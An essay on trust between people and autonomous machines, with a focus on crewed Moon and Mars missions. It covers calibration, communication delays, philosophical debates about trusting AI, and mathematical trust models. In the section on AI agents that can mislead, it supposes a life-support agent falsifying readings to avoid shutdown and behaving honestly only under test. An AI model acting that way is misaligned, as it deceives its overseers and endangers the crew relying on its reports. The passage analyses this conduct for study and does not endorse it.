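# Trust between people and autonomous machines, on Earth and on long space missions

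## What it means for people and machines to trust each other

Engineers, psychologists and philosophers all study trust between people and autonomous machines. An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle or AI system that makes some decisions without waiting for a person's command. Research on trust in such machines grew out of a practical concern in the 1980s and 1990s that people relied too much on some automated systems and too little on others. Most of this research still concerns people's trust in machines, but a smaller body of work studies how far a machine should rely on the people it works with.

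In 2016 Riccardo Bevilacqua, a space roboticist, described a case in The Conversation in which a person and a machine must each anticipate the other. An astronaut on a spacewalk is repairing damage to the outside of a spacecraft. A small free-flying craft stays close to her as a floating toolbox, carrying her tools and spare parts, while another robot clamps pieces together until she can fasten them. The toolbox has to predict where she will need it next and get there without getting in her way, and she has to predict whether it is about to move there. If a part comes loose, both must react at once, even though weightlessness makes it hard to tell which way one is facing and the physics of moving around another body is counterintuitive.

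We can ask both whether the astronaut can trust the robot and whether the robot should trust the astronaut. The robot's software has to act on some answer to the second question. When the robot hands her a wrench, it either waits for a sign that she has hold of it or lets go on the assumption that her grip is good.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and delegation

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that another agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Uncertainty and vulnerability belong in the definition because there is little need for trust without them. For example, an astronaut who could see a robot's whole plan and stop the robot without any loss would hardly need to trust it.

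Trustworthiness is how far a person or machine deserves to be relied on for a given task. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) defines a system's trustworthiness as its real competence, given how much authority it has and what its actions could bring about. By that definition, the same navigation software might be trustworthy enough to carry tools but not to dock a crewed capsule.

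Reliance is the observable act of leaving a task to another agent, whether or not one trusts it. Bevilacqua used his robot vacuum cleaner but did not trust it, so he cleared away cables and closed doors, often daily, to guard against what it might do. Lee and See place trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, but other factors can stop trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, Hobbs and colleagues report that people under a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it.

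Nobody can infer a person's trust directly from their behavior, though researchers have often tried. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no agreed definition of "appropriate trust" and a persistent confusion between trust and reliance. They describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system (a program that gives specialist advice) helped users match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

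Delegation goes further than reliance because the person hands over both a task and the right to decide how to do it. The astronaut relies on the robot when she tells it to hold position two metres to her left. Telling it to keep the tools within reach is delegation, because the robot now chooses the path, the distance and when to move. Hobbs and colleagues describe autonomy in space this way, as authority that people give a machine within limits.

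### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Calibration is how closely trust in an agent matches that agent's trustworthiness for the task. Suppose a machine sorts sensor readings into normal and faulty and is right 90% of the time. Ann believes it is right 99% of the time, Bill 90% and Carla 50%. Bill's trust is well calibrated. Ann overtrusts the machine and Carla undertrusts it.

A hypothetical example shows how much time the mismatch can waste. Checking one of the machine's answers takes 2 minutes, sorting a reading by hand takes 3 minutes, and repairing an error that slips through takes 40 minutes. A user who thinks the machine is right with probability *p* expects to spend 40(1 − *p*) minutes per reading if they accept its answers unchecked, or 2 + 3(1 − *p*) minutes if they check every answer and redo the wrong ones by hand. Each user picks the option they expect to take the least time.

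| User | Belief | Expected minutes: accept / check / by hand | Choice | Real average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 99% | 0.4 / 2.03 / 3 | Accepts unchecked | 4 minutes |
| Bill | 90% | 4 / 2.3 / 3 | Checks | 2.3 minutes |
| Carla | 50% | 20 / 3.5 / 3 | Works by hand | 3 minutes |

The ranking depends on how much time is at stake. If an unnoticed error wastes only 10 minutes, accepting answers unchecked becomes the best policy, and both Ann and Bill adopt it. Ann's belief is as wrong as before, but it will not show in her behaviour again until the stakes rise.

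Parasuraman and Riley gave the two kinds of bad reliance their usual names in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that could have helped. Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and undertrust tends to produce disuse. But overtrust and undertrust are attitudes, and people may not act on them, for the reasons above.

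Disuse can be reasonable. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, and its alarm never misses it but also goes off by mistake once every 100 hours, the crew will hear about eleven alarms every 1,000 hours, ten of them false. A crew member who comes to doubt each alarm is well calibrated, but will probably ignore the real one.

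A single figure for calibration also omits two properties of trust that Lee and See describe. The first is *resolution*, or how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what the machine can do. If dust on the sensors cuts the sorting machine's accuracy from 90% to 60%, and Bill's confidence falls only to 85%, his trust has poor resolution. The second is *functional specificity*, or how far a person trusts one function of a machine separately from the rest. Bill might have good reason to accept the machine's results for pressure but check its results for temperature.

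### What trust rests on

The best-known account of why one agent trusts another comes from the study of workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. (Lee and See prefer "attitude" because a willingness to act already mixes in workload, self-confidence and other influences on behaviour.) Mayer and colleagues name three grounds for it:

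- **Ability** is skill within a particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do good to the one who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is adherence to a set of principles that the one who trusts finds acceptable.

Ability, honesty and goodwill can each be missing while the others are present. A mentor may be able and honest but have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who would then hesitate to confess a mistake to him. Predictability does not make up for a missing quality. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Nobody brings him any because everyone can predict what he will do. Similarly, an astronaut on a spacewalk might know exactly where a robot is going and still not want it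 near her visor.

The idea of ability applies easily to machines, but goodwill and principles do not, and philosophers dispute whether "trust" is the right word without them. Lee and See avoid this problem by sorting what a person needs to know about a machine into performance, process and purpose. For the floating toolbox, performance is how often it has held its position, and process is the rule by which it picks a path. Purpose is what its designers built it to put first, which might be staying within her reach or saving its own fuel.

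The balance between intentions and ability is different when a robot has to trust an astronaut. The robot has little reason to doubt that she means well, but her ability varies with the time of day, her fatigue and how recently she practised the repair, so she can give a mistaken command in good faith.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"The trust between astronaut and robot" can mean three things. The first is the astronaut's trust in the robot, an attitude she can report in a questionnaire. The second is *inferred human trust*, the robot's estimate of how much she trusts it, which its software computes as a number from signs such as how often she turns to look at it or takes over control. (Some papers call this estimate "natural trust", which can be confused with the attitude itself.) The third is *artificial trust*, the robot's estimate of how far it can rely on her for a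 task.

A person's trust in a robot, the robot's estimate of that trust, and the robot's trust in the person can differ widely at the same moment. Suppose an astronaut is 80% confident that a robot will bring the right tool. The robot detects that she keeps turning towards it and estimates her confidence at 40%, but she is turning to see the hatch behind it. The robot also estimates a 95% chance that she will clip the tool to her suit correctly, when after five hours of work the true chance is nearer 80%.

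Her confidence should match the robot's actual performance, the robot's estimate of her confidence should match what she actually feels, and the 95% should match how reliably she now clips on tools. The robot underestimates her trust, so it may slow down and explain itself to someone who only wants the wrench. It also trusts her too much, so it may let go of the wrench too soon. Increasing her trust in the robot would not correct this second error.

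### Why distance sharpens both questions

On the International Space Station, a crew can share these judgements with people on the ground. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 80 specialists at any moment watch the data, look for anomalies, plan responses and follow the crew through procedures. This depends on near-instant contact. The astronaut Serena Auñón-Chancellor says in El Español's *La astronauta de la NASA que pasó más de 200 días* (2026) that crews in low orbit are connected to Earth, but that this model stops working at the Moon.

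During the Apollo missions, a signal took about 1.25 seconds to travel one way between Earth and the Moon, according to a NASA presentation (2022). Crews of the current Artemis programme should expect longer delays because the network of ground antennas adds its own. Parisi and colleagues give 5 to 14 seconds for the round trip, while another NASA presentation gives roughly 3 to 10 seconds each way, so the estimates do not quite agree. The Moon can also block the signal completely. Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, lost contact for roughly 40 minutes on the far side, according to Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*.

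A crew on Mars would be much more isolated than one on the Moon. Glaze, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Why Moon and Mars?*, give a one-way communication delay of 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where the planets are. McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, calculated that the delay would peak at 21 to 22 minutes for four possible missions leaving Earth in 2039. A question and its answer take at least twice the one-way time. Each of those missions would also lose contact for two to three weeks when the Sun came between the crew and Earth. A relay spacecraft well to one side of the Sun could bridge the gap, but it would add about five minutes each way. The crew also couldn't easily come home, since a return from the Moon takes days and one from Mars takes months, if an early return is possible at all.

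As communication delays grow, a crew first loses the ability to rely on someone on Earth to stop a mistake in progress. During Apollo 16, mission control noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told his crewmate to secure them before they snagged. Parisi and colleagues estimate that mission control starts to lose this kind of oversight at delays of 5 to 10 seconds. When the round trip takes around 10 minutes, the crew probably has to make all immediate decisions itself. They had no mission data for delays above three seconds, so these thresholds are informed guesses based on working through past incidents on paper.

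In one of those incidents, in 2013, a pump in one of the station's two cooling loops shut down, which put critical systems at risk of overheating. Controllers on the ground restarted the loop, worked out which systems to power down and investigated in shifts for 12 days. If messages took 20 minutes each way, a crew of four would face some 30 alarms alone. Parisi and colleagues would assign two of them to restart the pump, one acting and one checking, and the other two to decide what to switch off. Controllers could still help with planning and analysis, but they could not take over the emergency response.

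Four people cannot do the work of 80 specialists without a lot of help from machines. If the crew trusts its diagnostic software too little, it has nobody else to give the work to, and if it trusts the software too much, nobody on Earth can catch an error in time. A similar problem arises with how far the software should trust the crew. If a tired astronaut orders a valve shut when the software's reading indicates that it should stay open, the software cannot wait 40 minutes for Houston to decide, so its designers have to settle beforehand how much weight her order carries.

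No crew has travelled farther than just beyond the Moon, so nobody has observed trust in either direction at the distance of Mars. The evidence comes from elsewhere. Philosophers argue over what trust requires, and theorists model it mathematically and work out when a machine should yield to a person. In laboratories, experimenters observe how people rely on machines and on signals of what a robot is about to do. Investigators reconstruct accidents on Earth, and space agencies have decades of records from rovers and probes. Volunteers live in isolation on simulated missions, known as analog missions, and researchers survey and interview astronauts, specialists and the public about what they would leave to a machine.

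## Philosophical arguments on whether machines can be trusted, or can trust

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can trust a machine as she trusts a colleague. Some hold that she can only rely on it, and much of their argument goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), an essay about trust between people. Baier argued that we trust people, rather than merely rely on them, when we rely on their goodwill towards us. For example, if someone has poisoned food in the only local shop, customers may still rely on fear of the new security guards to deter their fellow shoppers from doing the same, even though they no longer trust those shoppers.

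Baier's other example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on his habits rather than his goodwill. People who trust others can, in Baier's words, be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

On this account, trust also involves discretion, because we let someone take care of a thing we value and leave them some choice about how to do it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant well. Discretion also makes bad work easy to hide. A careless surgeon or plumber can pass off the result as an honest judgement that turned out badly, and so keep our trust and the opportunity to harm us again.

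A hypothetical case helps to compare the positions that follow. A crew is four months into a flight to Mars, and a computer controls the equipment that removes carbon dioxide from their air. Before launch, the controller's maker should have tested how it responds when a sensor slowly drifts out of adjustment, but skipped the test to meet a deadline. When a sensor does drift during the flight, the software treats the falling readings as correct and slows the equipment down, and the crew wake with headaches in dangerous air. The question for each position is whether anyone has betrayed the crew.

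On Baier's account the controller has not, because it is in the same position as Kant's habits. The maker is a better candidate. The crew left their air in its care, it had discretion over how to make the controller safe, and it was able to conceal its negligence. (Baier counts firms and nations among the "persons" one can trust.)

### The argument that people can rely on AI but not trust it

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission called for "trustworthy AI" and applied the phrase to the technology itself as well as to the people behind it. Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that this is a mistake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

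1. If Ann trusts Bill to do something, she is confident that he will do it, thinks him competent to do it, and is vulnerable if he does not.
2. Bill must also be capable of betraying her, and she must expect him to act from goodwill towards her or from a commitment to do what he ought to do.
3. Acting from goodwill means being moved by the thought that someone is counting on you. AI has no feelings, so nothing it does matters to it and nothing can move it in this way.
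4. Acting from a commitment means that others can hold you responsible and blame you if you fail. Nobody can sensibly blame an AI system.
5. AI therefore meets the conditions in the first premise but not those in the second, and what is left is reliance.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which some theorists reject. They treat trust as a rational prediction that someone will do as expected, whatever the motive, and Ryan agrees that AI could satisfy that definition. He objects that the definition counts too much as trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. The definition also leaves out some real trust, because people sometimes trust without a good record to go on, as when they make peace treaties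 with those who have broken their word before.

Some philosophers have argued that nobody controls a learning machine closely enough to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that a carmaker whose self-driving software causes a crash cannot excuse itself by pointing to the software's autonomy. His practical worry is that calling AI "trustworthy" would make such excuses easier. If an inquiry into the headaches on the Mars flight concluded that "the controller betrayed the crew's trust", it might never examine the skipped test.

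This worry is reasonable, but it does not depend on the rest of the argument. An inquiry could say that the crew trusted the controller and still hold the maker to account. The argument from betrayal is also weaker than it looks. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a philosophical paper on Baier's distinction, points out that many readers drop the words "or at least let down". A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post is let down, but hardly betrayed, if the defender fails. If trust without the possibility of betrayal is common, a machine's inability to betray anyone does not show that nobody can trust it.

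However, the paper's own definition of trusting does not obviously cover a life-support controller. It defines trusting as making oneself reliant on someone within a joint enterprise, in which each party does its part assuming that the other is doing theirs. The controller seems more like equipment used in the enterprise than a party to it.

### Trust that a machine will keep a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, accept that AI has no real intentions, but they keep the word "trust" and define it in terms of contracts instead of Baier's goodwill. A contract is any stated or implied requirement, such as "keep carbon dioxide below the limit even if one sensor drifts". A machine is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the machine with respect to that contract if she believes it can keep the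 contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.

Trust of this kind is *warranted* only if the machine's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose checking this by measuring how much people trust the machine, making the machine better or worse at keeping the contract, and then measuring their trust again. If their trust does not change, something else was causing it, such as a polished display.

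If engineers had secretly replaced the Mars flight's controller before launch with one that handled sensor drift perfectly, the crew would have been just as confident, because nobody had run a test that could distinguish the two. Their trust that the controller would handle drift was therefore unwarranted, and would have been unwarranted even if the controller had worked. Their trust that it would cope with healthy sensors may still have been fully warranted, if the maker had tested for that. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on a machine's record or test results *extrinsic* and describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation, which failed here because it did not cover sensor drift.

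The contract view also answers part of Ryan's worry, since a contract implies that the developer is obliged to meet it. But several objections remain. Mehrotra and colleagues note that a person's belief that a machine will keep a contract is not necessarily appropriate, because it may have nothing to do with what the machine can do. Jacovi and colleagues would agree, and their notion of warrant is meant to address this problem.

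A harder objection is that contractual trust is only an estimate. *Trust in AI* (2022) turns contractual trustworthiness into a score, the subjective likelihood that the model will succeed on the contract given the evidence about its behaviour. Ryan could say that this is only reliance. The best reply is probably that trust also requires vulnerability, since Jacovi and colleagues hold that there is no trust where the person runs no risk. An inspector on Earth and an astronaut on board might both give the controller a 99% chance of keeping the air safe, but only the astronaut would be in danger if it failed.

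The most important objection for long missions is that no contract covers everything. A reader of Baier's essay suggested to her that a child sent to post a letter has no discretion. Baier replied that the authorities in Washington seal the mailboxes on Inauguration Day. A parent who sends a child out that day trusts the child to have the sense to bring the letter home and not leave it on the ledge. A contract for the controller can include a clause for surprises, such as "alert the crew if the readings disagree", but the drifting sensor may be the only one in its module, with no other reading to compare it against. A crew needs more judgement the further it goes beyond what anyone planned for, and a contract cannot specify that judgement in advance.

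### Trust that grows from living with a machine

Both Ryan and the defenders of contracts assume that a person assesses a machine and then decides whether to trust it. The social account of trust starts from the fact that people seldom do this. Baier observed that trust often grows slowly and without anyone noticing, and that infants trust their parents long before they can assess them. After four months of breathing the air and hearing a calm voice report that all is well, a crew already trusts the controller, and any assessment comes later, if at all.

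Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, applied this approach to robots in 2012. According to Ryan, Coeckelbergh holds that robots do not meet the usual criteria for trust, but that people may still have "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust" in them because robots appear to them as something like another person. This kind of trust depends on how the robot appears within the relationship, so the robot need not have any inner goodwill.

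The social account explains why the crew might well feel betrayed by the voice that told them the air was fine, which the contract view does not. O'Neil (2017), in *Betraying Trust*, distinguishes being disposed to feel betrayed from actually being betrayed. The social account explains the feeling but gives the crew no grounds for thinking the controller wronged them.

It also doesn't show them whether they should have trusted the controller. Ryan calls quasi-trust misplaced trust and thinks it can deceive people about what AI can do. In *Trusting Social Robots*, Paula Sweeney (2022) argues that a social robot's façade both makes the robot easier to trust and threatens to undermine that trust. She concludes that trust in such robots, unlike trust in people, must rest on a separate judgement of whether the product is reliable. That seems right for life support. A friendly voice doesn't help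 a system remove carbon dioxide, and it may make the crew slower to check the air with a hand-held meter.

### Trust in the people and institutions behind the machine

Another answer is that the crew trusted the company that built the controller and the agency that approved it, but never the controller itself. Ryan gives the example of eBay, whose users rely on its software to process a sale but trust the company to protect them from fraud. Jacovi and colleagues agree that when trust in an AI system comes from trust in its developer, it is trust between people through the machine. Philosophers disagree about whether such trust is placed in the institution itself or in the many individuals in it, but either way someone can be blamed.

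On this view, the verdict depends on what people knew and said. If the maker forgot the test, it was negligent and let the crew down, but "betrayal" seems too strong a word. If it skipped the test and signed a certificate saying otherwise, it abused its discretion and hid the abuse, which is the danger Baier thought trust brings. If the maker reported the gap but the agency accepted the risk and never told the crew, the agency is the one that failed them.

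*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* sets a stricter standard for betrayal by requiring a breach of loyalty. An author who never delivers a promised paper lets the journal's editor down, but may betray him by sending it to a rival journal. By this standard, even a false certificate from a commercial supplier might be fraud rather than betrayal. The agency's silence comes closer to betrayal, because a crew and its colleagues on the ground arguably owe each other a loyalty that a customer and a supplier do not.

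However, trust in institutions cannot replace a judgement about the machine. An honest and careful company can still build a flawed controller, and a crew that despises the company may have four months of independent air measurements showing that its product works. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from three workshops, lists as an open problem whether people's trust in an AI system can be separated from their trust in the humans behind it. It adds that who introduced the system to the team may also matter. For a crew in flight, that could be a commander whom they trust for reasons unrelated to the system.

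### AI agents that can mislead

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and the systems in his examples have little room to choose. In one example, taken from the philosopher Herman Tavani, a robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light even though its owner's wife urgently needs to reach a hospital. The owner feels let down, but Tavani concedes that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot's program left it no alternative.

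AI agents now plan over many steps and choose among alternatives, and some have broken their operators' rules. An agent running the life support might have the goals of keeping the air safe and avoiding shutdowns. If it detected the drifting sensor, and reporting the fault would trigger a shutdown, it might report normal readings instead. This would be much closer to Baier's careless plumber than to Kant's habits, because the agent would be using its discretion to hide what it had done.

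Whether an agent's false report amounts to betrayal depends on goodwill and blame. The agent can fall short of goodwill only if it is capable of it, and producing a false report does not show that it is. Ryan would add that the agent feels nothing and that punishing it would be pointless. But his demand for feelings is stricter than Baier's essay seems to require, since she allowed that people can trust firms, which have no feelings of their own. One could answer that a firm consists of people who have feelings and can be moved by the thought that others are counting on them. If that answer is right, an agent meets only part of Baier's condition. Whether it meets the rest depends on whether anything can matter to it, which its behaviour alone may not show.

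If trust comes in levels, the question of whether machines can be trusted doesn't need an all-or-nothing answer. Tavani (2015), in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, ties the level to how autonomous the machine is, how much the person risks, and whether the two interact directly. An agent that controls a crew's air supply would rank near the top on all three.

But being a possible object of trust is different from deserving trust. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) separates three questions: whether people can trust social robots, whether such robots can be trustworthy, and whether people should trust them. An agent's ability to deceive its crew makes it a more plausible object of trust, but weakens the case that it is trustworthy or that the crew should trust it. That ability also weakens the evidence that the contract view depends on. An older kind of controller either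 passes or fails a drift test, but an agent might report honestly during the test and not afterwards, so its maker would have to show that it could pass only if it would also be honest in flight.

### Whether a machine can trust a person

Suppose the ordinary controller has to depend on an astronaut to replace a filter by hand before she goes to sleep. The controller can save power by switching off a backup unit overnight, but the air will then turn bad if she forgets the filter. It estimates a 97% chance that she will replace it and switches the backup off. Has the controller trusted her, or has it only made an estimate?

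The argument for calling this trust is that the controller acts on its prediction, and if she fails, it will not achieve its goal of keeping the air safe. A program that only logged the 97% would make the same prediction without depending on her. Lee and See's definition of trust mentions goals, uncertainty and vulnerability, and on a functional reading all three are present here. Tielman and colleagues similarly speak of artificial trust when an agent uses such an estimate to decide whether to rely on someone. They say that human trust inspired the mechanism but that the two need not be the same.

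The controller's limited knowledge supports this case. Baier wrote in a later article, quoted in ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, that only those with limited knowledge, and usually even less control, can give trust. An all-knowing and all-powerful God therefore could not trust anyone. The controller does not face this obstacle, because it can neither foresee whether she will change the filter nor make her do it.

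The case against saying that the controller trusts the crew is that it may not care what happens to them. If the air turns bad, the crew suffer and the controller does not. That alone does not rule out trust, because people often trust on behalf of others. A nurse who leaves a patient's medicine to a colleague trusts the colleague, although the patient would bear the harm. But the nurse cares what happens to the patient. Jacovi and colleagues make it a condition of risk that the one who trusts sees the bad outcome as undesirable. The controller's software may attach a large penalty to high carbon dioxide, but that is not obviously the same as caring about it. Ryan's third premise therefore also applies to machines trusting people, since a person cannot let down a machine to which nothing matters, even if the machine was wrong about her.

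Tielman and colleagues report that some researchers regard trust as exclusively human and would rather speak of a machine's "expectations" or a person's "reliability". There are also practical objections to the word. People may not like a machine classing them as untrustworthy, and a machine that can distrust people might overrule them when it should not. Tielman and colleagues reply that it makes sense for an agent to have a realistic picture of its teammates. For example, an agent that needs help should ask someone nearby and idle rather than someone busy and far away, and this kind of "distrust" is not insulting. They still prefer that the agent err towards trusting people too much in morally sensitive situations.

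The functional reading is enough to decide when a machine should depend on a person, but it does not support the moral claims that go with trust between people. If the astronaut logs the filter as replaced when she has not touched it, she makes the controller's estimate wrong, but she lets down, and perhaps betrays, her sleeping crewmates rather than the controller.

Designers can still test whether the controller's estimate is warranted by adapting the check that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for people's trust in machines. They can vary the astronaut's reliability, for instance by comparing her when rested and after a sixteen-hour day, and see whether the controller's 97% changes. If it stays the same, it is not based on her reliability. It is hard to know how much the estimate should change, because, as Tielman and colleagues point out, a person's trustworthiness is not easy to measure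 or even define.

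## Mathematical models of trust in both directions

A controller that switches off a backup unit because it estimates a 97% chance of a filter change needs a rule for calculating and updating that estimate. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers on such rules, published between 2013 and 2023. About half of the models compute inferred human trust (how much a person trusts the robot), another 40 compute artificial trust (how far the robot can rely on a person or another machine), and ten compute both.

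Estimating how much a person trusts it helps a robot predict when that person will take over. If an astronaut is likely to stop a robot arm halfway to a fragile sample, the arm may do better to start with a task she will let it finish. Artificial trust, the robot's trust in a person, helps it decide which tasks to leave to them. In an example from Vinanzi and colleagues, a robot setting a table with someone who often drops dishes might offer to carry the dishes and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery.

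*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) lists three components a robot needs to act on inferred human trust: a model of how trust changes, a model of how trust affects what the person does, and a method for choosing the robot's actions in light of both. The second component matters because people can take over for reasons other than low trust. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2006 model by Gao and Lee in which a person's preference for automation is their trust in it minus their confidence in doing the job themselves. Suppose an astronaut's trust in an autopilot stays at 0.7 all day. In the morning her self-confidence is 0.8, so she flies by hand. By evening it has dropped to 0.6, so she leaves the autopilot on.

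### The Beta model of a person's trust

Lee and Moray built one of the first equations for trust in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust in it after each trial. The equation predicts trust as a weighted sum of the previous trust and the plant's current and previous performance and faults. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nothing in the model explains why trust should be a sum of these terms. A weighted sum also gives a fault the same effect on a newcomer as on someone with long experience, and it can predict trust below zero or above the top of the scale.

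Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, avoid both problems by treating trust as a quantity that follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for values between 0 and 1. Two running totals, *a* and *b*, set the shape of the curve, and its average is the predicted trust:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a different weight to *b*. The starting values represent what the person expected before seeing the robot act. For example, suppose *a* and *b* both start at 1, a success has weight 1, and a failure has weight 3.

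| What has happened so far | *a* | *b* | Predicted trust | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | none |
| 6 successes | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Then 1 failure | 7 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Then 21 more successes | 28 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Then another failure | 28 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

After six successes and one failure, predicted trust is 7/11, or about 0.64, while the robot has succeeded 6/7 of the time, or about 0.86. It takes 21 consecutive successes to return trust to its level before the failure. A second failure at that point lowers trust less because the person has seen much more of the robot's performance by then. Guo and Yang chose this form of model because earlier experiments had found that trust depends on previous trust, that failures usually affect it more than successes do, and that it stabilizes with experience.

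Even with these weights, a success can change trust more than a failure does. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 9, trust is 0.10. A success raises it to 0.18 and a failure lowers it only to 0.08, since someone who expects failure learns little from another one.

The model also predicts that the person's trust rating will never reach the robot's success rate. With a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, her trust settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. This isn't necessarily undertrust, because a trust rating is not a probability, and she may give failures extra weight if a failure harms her more than a success helps her. But if the robot took 0.75 as her estimate of its success rate, it might try to correct her even though her actual estimate was accurate.

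Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who flew four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. An imperfect detector alerted them to threats, and they reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model started with typical values estimated from the other 38, adjusted them over the person's first ten trials, and then received a new trust report only every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a model described below. The comparison is unfair to OPTIMo because it normally also uses the person's behaviour, and Guo and Yang removed that part so that all three models had the same data.

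The model did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang sorted them into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed roughly as the model predicted, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also fitted a Beta model to each participant and found three types. A crew of four could easily include someone whose trust the model cannot predict, and studying more participants would not solve that problem.

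The model is meant to spare people from questionnaires, but it was more accurate when they reported their trust more often. The error was 0.059 when Guo and Yang's participants reported every 2 trials and 0.085 when they reported every 25.

The participants finished in about an hour, but on a long mission several of the model's assumptions would cause trouble. One is that the robot's ability never changes. Suppose a robot has succeeded 1,000 times, so that *a* is 1,001 and *b* is 1, and then a joint wears out and it fails three times in a row. Predicted trust falls only from 0.999 to 0.990, but a real astronaut would probably stop using the robot. A designer could give evidence less weight as it ages, as Boer and colleagues did in a 2013 model of trust in sources of information, but would then have to decide how quickly to reduce the weight.

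The order of events also does not affect the final level of trust in the Beta model. If the failure in the table had come first, trust would have dropped to 0.20 and then climbed to the same 0.64 after six successes. Experiments by Desai and colleagues found that early failures left people with much lower trust than later ones did. If that effect lasts, the model's two totals cannot represent it.

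### Inferring trust from what a person does

The Beta model infers trust mostly from the robot's record. If an astronaut has just taken the controls, that is also evidence about her trust. Xu and Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, or OPTIMo (2015), uses both kinds of evidence. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes it as a way to estimate a supervisor's trust in real time, so that the robot can try to repair that trust when it falls too low.

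OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how quantities change over a series of time steps. The person's trust is hidden, but the robot's performance and the person's interventions, among other things, are visible. At each step, the software predicts how the robot's performance has changed the person's trust, then corrects the prediction using what the person did.

A simplified version has only two levels of trust, high and low. Suppose a robot estimates a 70% chance that an astronaut's trust is high. It then makes a clumsy turn, which would cause one in five people with high trust to drop to low trust, so its estimate falls to 56%. Suppose also that after such a turn, people with high trust take control 10% of the time, and people with low trust 60% of the time.

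- If she takes over, the chance that her trust is high becomes (0.56 × 0.10) / (0.56 × 0.10 + 0.44 × 0.60), or about 18%.
- If she leaves the robot alone, it becomes (0.56 × 0.90) / (0.56 × 0.90 + 0.44 × 0.40), or about 74%.

In the second case the clumsy turn has left the estimate slightly higher than before, because her decision not to step in outweighed it.

This method is accurate only if the 10% and 60% figures are. If the astronaut often takes over to keep in practice, the true figure for high trust might be 40%, and her taking over should then lower the estimate only to about 46%. A robot using the wrong figures would mistake her practice for distrust. Other researchers estimate trust from brain activity, skin response or eye movements, but these signals also have more than one possible cause.

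### Planning around a person's trust

An estimate of trust is most useful to a robot that can plan several steps ahead. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a robot using a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the robot keeps a probability for each possible value. It then values each action by its immediate reward and by what the action will reveal or change.

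The task was to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object herself. Chen and colleagues assigned points to each outcome. The last column below is calculated from those points and shows how confident a person must be in the robot before letting it continue gives the higher expected score.

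| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

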